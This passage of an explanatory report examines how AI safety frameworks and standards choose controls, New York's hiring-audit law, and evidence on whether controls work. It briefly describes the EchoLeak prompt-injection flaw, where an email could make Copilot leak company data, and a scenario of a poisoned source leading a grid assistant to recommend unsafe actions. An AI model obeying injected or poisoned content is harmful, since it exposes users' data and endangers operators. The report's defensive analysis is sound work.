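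NIST considers process frameworks especially important where no performance measures exist. This is the best justification for the process-based approach of ISO/IEC 42001. A standard can require a company to have a procedure for testing its AI agent even if nobody knows what score the agent should reach.

NIST revised the plan after receiving 57 comments on its draft. In January 2025, the White House revoked the executive order behind the plan, but the version published that April (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) has only minor editorial changes.

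### Agreement among countries

ISO develops a standard in six stages:

1. A committee votes on whether to start the project.
2. A group of experts writes a working draft.
3. The committee's members comment until they reach consensus.
4. ISO's national members vote on the draft and send comments.
5. They vote on a final text, unless the previous vote made this unnecessary.
6. ISO publishes the standard.

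ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in the United Kingdom. They nominate experts from companies, government, universities and other organisations. Consensus means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees.

In the fourth stage, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the only voters are 32 participating countries, nine of them can block it. The experts know this from the start, so they have good reason to look for wording that nobody will oppose. "Define and document a procedure" is much easier to agree on than a maximum error rate.

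A standard usually takes about three years to develop. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI began work on ISO/IEC 42001 around 2020 and published it in December 2023, so the project was well under way when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years of publication, and a standard that names particular attacks could be out of date before then.

Few researchers help write standards. NIST observes that many academics and practitioners at AI conferences know little about standards, and suggests a "roadshow" to interest them. Researchers also have little incentive to take part, since universities reward published papers more than three years of committee meetings. A finding may therefore reach a standard only through a committee member who knows about it or a practitioners' guide such as the AI Exchange, which OWASP credits with shaping ISO/IEC 27090.

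The European committees have a harder task. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, are writing the AI Act's harmonised standards. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including data, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public enquiry only in October 2025. OWASP still calls the cybersecurity standard a draft.

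The committee could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood. That standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives as well as to other people, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights from particular systems. Slow agreement on technical details left the Act without the standards it needed, which was a main reason for postponing its duties on high-risk systems.

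### Five possible filters

These procedures suggest five things that might decide whether a finding becomes a control, though all have exceptions: evidence of past harm, a measurable pass or fail, a responsible party with the necessary access, fit with existing security practice, and agreement among the people writing the framework.

Past harm affects when frameworks address a risk. NIST and its partner agencies published their practices for uncontrolled agents only after agents had broken into real companies. But OWASP wrote its first list before it had useful incident data, and NIST's generative AI profile covers help with biological weapons without a case of AI giving such help. Having many incidents doesn't guarantee a risk attention either, since misinformation has plenty and reached only seventh place.

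Controls with measurable results are easier to audit, but ISO/IEC 42001 requires many procedures without setting a pass mark, and the AI Act requires human oversight without specifying how many errors the overseer must catch. When no measure exists, framework writers often keep the subject and ask for a procedure instead of a result. They also leave out some things that are easy to measure. For example, the shop can calculate what share of planted refunds its reviewer catches, but none of the main frameworks calls for that figure.

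A deployer's checklist would leave out retraining the model because deployers lack access to the weights. Developers have the weights, so lack of access can't explain omissions from documents written for them. NIST's October practices and the EU code of practice are both for developers of advanced systems, but only the code includes checking for misalignment.

Existing security practice is a better guide to what framework writers include. Permission limits, logs, file hashes and shutdown procedures all existed before language models and quickly became controls. However, NIST's advice on confidence intervals came from statistics, and its guidance on uplift studies borrows from clinical trials, so a control may only need to resemble established practice in some field. Safety cases are a clear exception, since they are well established in aviation and nuclear power but rare in AI frameworks.

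ISO requires agreement before it publishes a standard, so its standards are limited to what people agree on almost by definition. NIST doesn't need anyone's consent, and the EU code of practice names misalignment even though Meta refused to sign the code. Agreement also isn't enough to get a finding included. Hardly anyone disputes that a test score needs an error bar, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require one.

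NIST's 2024 response to MIRI's proposals allows a rough comparison of past harm and fit with existing practice as filters. The proposals all reached NIST at the same time, with the same record of past harm. NIST accepted those that would have looked familiar to a security team and rejected most of those that treated the model as a possible opponent. This suggests that fit with existing practice mattered more, though NIST may have had other, unpublished reasons.

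Fit with existing practice therefore seems the best predictor of which findings become controls. Agreement seems to matter more for how precise the controls are, and past harm for when they appear. Such patterns are easy to find after the fact, so a fair test would be to predict what the next editions of the frameworks will include. If the pattern holds, separate identities for agents should become a standard control well before planting errors to test human reviewers does. Both are useful and cheap, but security teams already manage identities.

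### Standardising too early or too late

NIST warns that a standard written before the science is ready may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Such a standard can also give false assurance, because customers will trust a certificate without knowing how weak the method behind it is. It can also be hard to withdraw, because companies that have paid to comply have a reason to resist a better method, and ISO's slow revisions give them time to do so.

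Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, makes a related objection to adding controls for agents. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent produces it afresh each time, and that companies should concentrate on detecting failures quickly and learning from them. This is good advice for mistakes a company can reverse, but it helps much less with those it can't, such as an agent sending the customer database to a stranger.

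The main argument for acting early is that incident records contain little information about rare, severe harms. Suppose a failure has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $2 billion. The chance of seeing no case in ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so the failure would probably stay at the bottom of a list ranked by number of incidents for a decade. Its expected cost is $20 million a year. A failure that happens 2,000 times a year and costs $5,000 each time would rank first, even though its expected cost is only $10 million a year.

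Other industries have sometimes assessed risks before an accident happened. In 1975, a US government study used probabilities to examine possible nuclear reactor accidents, and drew attention to small leaks and operator error. Both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island four years later. But the nuclear engineers had decades of data on valves and pumps, while nobody has comparable data on how often an AI agent pursues the wrong goal, so the 1% in the example could be 10% or one in a million. Framework writers who acted on every such possibility would fill their documents with controls against things that will never happen, leaving companies less time for ordinary failures.

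Near-misses and experiments can supply some of the missing evidence. Airlines and regulators learn from incidents in which nobody was hurt, and NIST and its partner agencies now include near-misses in their advice on agents. Writers can also match the strength of a requirement to the strength of the evidence. ISO publishes technical specifications for subjects still under development and reviews them after three years. It used this form for its guidance on explainability.

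The case against early standards is strong when a framework would prescribe a method, but much weaker when it would name a risk or ask developers to disclose what they tested. NIST's warning about immature science therefore did not justify leaving misaligned goals out of its 2024 profile, because NIST could have named the risk and left the choice of method for later.

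## Whether organisations apply the controls and whether they work

A control in a framework reduces harm only if organisations apply it and it works under their conditions. Most of the evidence on whether companies apply controls comes from the companies themselves, but outsiders have checked what employers did under New York City's rules on hiring software. Fewer studies measure whether a control prevents harm, and some of the most useful come from outside AI.

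### What companies report

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys of business leaders conducted with the consultancy McKinsey in 2024 and 2025. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. In 2025, 36% cited ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their practices, and 33% cited NIST's framework.

These answers are weak evidence that companies apply controls, because a company can have a policy without following it and be influenced by a standard without applying any of its controls. The survey also rated companies' practices from 1 to 4, based on their own answers. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3. At level 2 a company is still integrating its practices, and at level 3 all the necessary ones are in place, so the average is still below the level that companies need to reach.

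Self-reporting probably overstates how widely organisations apply the controls. A senior manager knows whether a policy exists but may not know whether anyone follows it, and has little reason to volunteer that nobody does. The survey also has no respondents from China.

The answers about incidents are less flattering:

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation had an AI incident | 8% | 8% |
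| It had three to five incidents (of those with any) | 30% | 50% |
| Its incident response was "excellent" | 28% | 18% |
| Its incident response "needs improvement" | 13% | 21% |

Yet the share of respondents who said their AI policies had reduced the number of incidents rose by eight percentage points, according to *A view from DC* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Both results could be true if companies used AI more and their policies prevented some of the extra incidents. But a manager's belief that a policy worked is weak evidence that it did. The second row of the table is also uncertain because few companies reported any incidents; in a survey of 1,000 companies, 8% would be only 80.

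Developers became less open over the same period. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers disclose about their models, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. This is a problem for deployers, because much of the advice they get amounts to asking the supplier for information.

### What a certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is better evidence than a survey answer because an outside auditor has examined the organisation's records. But the certificate covers only the scope stated on it, which the organisation proposes. A supplier could certify the team behind one product and sell a customer a different product that the certificate doesn't cover.

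A certified AI product can still have a security flaw. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents, remained vulnerable for some weeks after Microsoft announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in March 2025. In January, researchers at the company Aim Security had reported a flaw, later named EchoLeak, that could have let an outsider obtain a company's internal data by sending an email to an employee. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May and said it had affected no customers.

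The standard covers a company's processes, and Microsoft's repair of the flaw is some evidence that those processes worked, so the auditor didn't necessarily make a mistake. Somebody had to attack Copilot to learn whether it could leak data.

A test result applies only to the version that the testers attacked, and the supplier may change the product the following month. The shop should therefore ask for the certificate and its scope, along with recent test results for the product it plans to buy.

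### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 made measuring discrimination a legal duty for some employers. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 60 of 200 women (30%), the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

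Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example would have to select 80 women to reach 0.8. Small samples can produce a low ratio by chance. If the tool had screened only 20 men and 20 women and selected ten of the men and six of the women, the ratio would also be 0.6, but the gap between the selection rates would be 1.3 standard errors, compared with 4.2 in the larger group.

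Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met its duty under this law. Publishing that ratio may also give a rejected candidate evidence for a discrimination claim.

### What a missing audit proves

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

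The law leaves employers to judge whether it applies to them, so we can't conclude that about 95% of them broke it. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. If the shop's manager says that the tool's score counts no more than the interview, the shop needs no audit, and an outsider can hardly check whether that is true.

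Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer with no visible audit is breaking the law. The employer may use no such tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. It may also have notified candidates by email, or posted the documents where the students did not find them.

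The study does not establish how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so the share of covered employers that published an audit is unknown. The 18 audits would put that share at 90% if the law covered 20 employers, but at 9% if it covered 200.

Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. This may have helped or harmed applicants, depending on how fair its human recruiters were.

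There is some evidence that employers withheld audits. In a companion study, auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. An employer might reasonably calculate that risking the penalty is cheaper than publishing an audit that could lead to a discrimination case. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

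Missing audits would be more informative if the city required every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement of why the law doesn't apply. An employer that filed nothing would then clearly be in breach, and inspectors could check a sample of the statements.

### What the published audits show

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

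These results conflict less than they seem to, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 30 ratios and each has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as in the first study, about half of such audits will contain at least one ratio below 0.8. An employer could accurately describe nearly all its ratios as acceptable even though one group of applicants did badly.

Missing data are a bigger problem. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the tool selected between 40 and 90 of 150 women, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. By this method, 70% of the ratios that could be checked might have been below 0.8. That figure rests on the extreme assumption that all the applicants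 with missing data belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, it fell to 28%.

Some audits contained little information about real hiring. An auditor may use test data when there are too few real records, and in some cases the test data included randomly generated scores. Employers may also pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit based mostly or entirely on other companies' applicants. If those companies set a different passing score, the result may be useless for judging the employer's own hiring.

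The rules leave much of the method to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors must decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law puts the duty on the employer that deploys the software. Most employers lease it, so the developer holds much of the evidence, and neither the employer nor its auditor usually has the training data.

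### Enforcement of the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.

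Enforcement also depended on complaints, and the city's telephone service misdirected 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring tools. Even if the service directed every call correctly, it would receive few complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making was among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Enforcement may improve with the added resources, but the department still has to find employers that wrongly decided the law did not cover them. The city has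 a similar problem with its own use of AI, because it relies on its agencies to report which tools they have, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law had reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

### Evidence that controls reduce harm

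A different kind of audit does seem to have led to improvements. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates of three companies' systems for identifying sex from photographs of faces. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the systems later that year, the error rates for this group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

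This comparison is limited because nobody had measured the other two companies' systems earlier, and the three audited companies may have adjusted theirs to do well on that kind of photograph. Still, the improvement was large and fast. Outsiders had chosen the test and named the companies, whereas under Local Law 144 the employer hires the auditor and decides whether the law applies.

Most of the evidence on technical controls comes from experiments. Permission limits reduced the success of prompt injection in benchmarks, and an automated classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did. These results are good reasons to use the controls, but they don't measure how much money or personal data the controls would keep a typical business from losing.

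Documentation has weaker support. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes model-focused audits and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" that organisations perform without considering how they lead to safe outcomes. It draws on disaster research that found accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. A good test score for a model therefore does not by itself show that the system around it is safe.

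One of their examples is a model that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of past treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. A document could have described the model accurately without anyone noticing the mistake.

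Their criticism describes the evidence fairly, but unvalidated controls may still work. For example, a record of which model version was running may help a company end an incident sooner, even if keeping the record doesn't prevent any incidents. The alternatives that Kroll and colleagues favour, such as senior safety roles and rewards for persistent critics, also rest largely on studies of past disasters. These studies can show how an organisation failed, but seldom how many others with the same faults had no disaster.

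Surgical checklists show that a requirement based on a promising study may not bring the same benefit when applied widely. In 2009, a study in eight hospitals around the world found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when the hospitals introduced a safety checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to use checklists, and the hospitals reported very high compliance. A 2014 study of 101 of them found no significant reduction in deaths or complications, although the compliance records alone would have suggested that the policy was a success. Perhaps staff ticked the boxes without changing how they worked, or perhaps the first study had overstated the benefit.

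### Obstacles in critical infrastructure

A control can also work in a laboratory and fail in a power station because the conditions differ. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, compares the two settings. Researchers often assume that they can test offline, in a controlled environment, with a model they can inspect. Power grids and water systems run continuously, depend on old equipment and leave little time for testing. Their operators may also use a supplier's model that they can't inspect.

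Suppose an electricity company can test its systems only twice a year, during maintenance, and its supplier updates the AI model every month. Ten of the year's 12 versions will run without a full test. The company could refuse the updates between tests, but it would then miss security fixes.

Slow approval can cancel the benefit of a good monitor. For example, a faulty assistant might give one wrong instruction every five minutes, and a monitor might detect the fault after one minute. If the engineer on duty then takes 30 minutes to reach a manager, and the manager takes another 60 to get an answer from the supplier, the assistant will give about 18 wrong instructions before anyone stops it. A monitor that responded in one second would hardly change that number. Allowing the engineer to switch the assistant off without approval would reduce it to one or two.

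The approval chain can be justified, because suddenly disconnecting a system that controls equipment may also be dangerous. The engineer needs a safe fallback, such as manual operation, and staff who still know how to use it. Thapa and colleagues list five criteria for judging whether a system is ready for such settings: time from detection to containment, explainability, resistance to attack, management of supply-chain risk and incident response.

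They also describe a scenario in which an attacker corrupts a source that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe action that appears to follow procedure, and a tired employee accepts it. Other systems may then reuse the false information, and recovery takes longer because it is unclear whether the operator or the supplier must diagnose the problem. The scenario is invented, but each step is plausible. A grid operator can prepare by agreeing in the contract who investigates, how quickly the supplier must respond and what the operator may shut down without asking.

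### Why incident counts mislead

The obvious way to judge a control is to count incidents before and after introducing it. This can give the wrong answer when the control also makes incidents easier to notice. Suppose the shop introduces better monitoring of its refund agent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds | 40 | 20 |
| Share that the shop notices | 10% | 60% |
| Incidents on record | 4 | 12 |

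The monitoring halved the harm and tripled the number of recorded incidents. A manager who looked only at the record might cancel it.

Public databases have the same weakness, and they don't show how much people used AI. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Incidents per use fell by 22% if AI use doubled over that year, but rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%. The counts also depend on how incidents are collected. Editors review each entry in the AI Incident Database, and its coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. An OECD monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

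### What a good test would measure

A better test would compare similar cases with and without the control and search both groups equally hard for harm. The shop could randomly assign refund requests to its usual process or to one with an extra check. A reviewer who didn't know which process handled a request would later examine the outcome. The shop would record wrongful refunds per 1,000 requests, the money lost, the time taken to stop each problem and the number of honest customers refused.

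Such a test may need a lot of data. If one refund in 1,000 is harmful and the control halves that rate, the shop would need about 47,000 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 200 requests a day, filling both groups would take 470 working days. Several companies could pool their results, or an insurer could compare claims from its customers. The insurer would have to account for careful companies being more likely both to adopt a control and to avoid losses for other reasons.

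Public agencies can run this kind of test too. California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random, so Levine, Toffel and Johnson could compare them with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. They reported in 2012 that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. New York could choose employers at random for a full inspection of their hiring tools and compare their later selection rates with those of the rest. It would have to collect hiring data from both groups, including employers that say the law doesn't apply to them.
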